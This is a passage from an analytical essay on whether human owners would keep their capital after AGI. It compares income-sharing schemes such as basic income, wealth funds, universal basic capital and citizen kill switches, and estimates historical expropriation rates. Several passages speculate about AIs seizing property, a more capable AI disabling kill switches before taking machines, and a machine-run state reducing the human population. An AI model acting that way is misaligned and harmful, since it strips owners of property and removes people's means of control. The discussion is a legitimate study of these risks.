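Caplan's objection to Hanson uses similar reasoning, since Caplan multiplied a small risk by the number of em generations in one human year. Some dangers would probably speed up. New industries would replace old ones sooner, and if AIs took over from one another every few months, human owners would often have to rely on a new set of AIs. Other dangers, such as a spendthrift heir or a hostile government winning an election, follow human lifespans and calendars. If half of the 0.5 per cent annual risk kept pace with the AI economy and the other half followed the human calendar, about 58 per cent of owners would remain after 20 years of change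 at ten times the past pace.

These percentages would also mean something different if human owners all lost their property in the same event, which might happen. In that case, 37 per cent would be the chance that all of them still had it, not the share of owners who did.

### Whether AI would end the shocks

Piketty argued that fortunes tend to concentrate until a shock, such as a large war or a prodigal heir, breaks them up. Trammell and Patel say these shocks could end if people used AI to make the world more stable or to give the dead more control over the wealth they leave. For example, a family could use AIs or legal trusts to stop its heirs from spending too much. Without shocks or strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and especially to those who saved the most and invested for the long run.

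They offer this as a condition and do not predict that it will be met. If it were met, the historical rates would greatly exaggerate the long-term danger, but owners would still have to get through the transition. At a hazard of 0.5 per cent and ten times the usual speed, about 61 per cent of owners would survive ten years, and they would be permanently secure if all danger then ended.

Preventing revolutions would remove only part of the risk, because established governments carried out many of the largest seizures. Henry VIII took the monasteries, and India's elected parliament abolished the princes' pensions. A government with a perfectly obedient army might be stable and still seize property. Trammell and Patel themselves recommend a high, progressive tax on capital, so they don't want the richest owners to keep everything, even if their wealth is otherwise secure.

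Even a stable world might not favour human owners. One reader of Trammell's essay thought the human share of capital would more likely fall to about zero because, as Millidge argues, AIs would know more than human investors and would own much of the new wealth.

### Payments or control

Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, people with no savings would need either payments from the state or property of their own. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, June 2026) compares proposals for sharing wealth in such an economy. The proposals differ in how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income.

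- Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash. Citizens influence companies only by voting for the governments that tax and regulate them.
- With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and distributes the dividends. It can also use its votes as a shareholder, wherever the companies go.
- Universal basic capital would give each citizen shares, along with the dividends and votes.
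- The most extreme version adds kill switches, which would let citizens shut down or even destroy some of the machines they own.

Trammell and Ho think it may be too pessimistic to worry that the state would stop paying a basic income once it no longer needed its citizens' work. Every developed country already makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour is worth little. Rich taxpayers support a legal system that punishes tax cheats, partly because it would punish them too if they stopped contributing. But Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset this arrangement.

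The Indian princes had nothing left to withhold when parliament stopped their pensions, which shows the risk of relying on payments. The comparison is limited because the princes were few, whereas a universal income would go to the whole electorate, who could vote to keep it. It would be much closer if elections no longer influenced the government.

Shares would give citizens more than a promise of payment, but somebody else would still have to enforce their ownership. Kill switches would give owners some power to enforce it themselves. Trammell and Ho compare using one to going on strike, and admit that a badly designed scheme would be immensely dangerous. Owners would also need to be sure that a more capable AI could not disable the switches before seizing the machines.

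Trammell and Patel think democracy might survive if ordinary people kept enough destructive power to demand a say. The reader who doubted that humans would keep their capital objected that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so they would be a poor threat against a state that ran on machines. The reader added that such a state might also see a large, free human population as a danger to be reduced.

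### How much a base rate can settle

A forecaster can start with the historical rates and then consider how AI might change them. Suppose the historical rate of loss is 0.5 per cent a year. If that rate still applies, human owners have a 78 per cent chance of keeping their property for 50 years. The chance is close to 100 per cent if AI ends the shocks at once, and 8 per cent if the annual risk is ten times higher.

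She might give the first possibility a weight of one half and the other two a quarter each, which makes the overall chance 66 per cent. If she instead gave the faster clock one half and the others a quarter each, it would be 49 per cent. Better historical evidence would help, because with the original weights the chance is 55 per cent if the past rate was 1 per cent a year and 76 per cent if it was 0.25 per cent. But she couldn't use that evidence to choose the weights, which depend on how AIs and future governments will behave.

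Some evidence on whether past rates apply to human owners could arrive before human labour becomes worthless. If AIs are allowed to own property, the first idle AI owners will be old models that have saved money and lost their jobs. Assadi's argument implies that newer AIs would defend those savings. If the newer AIs took the savings instead and the economy carried on as before, humans living on their capital would have good reason to worry.
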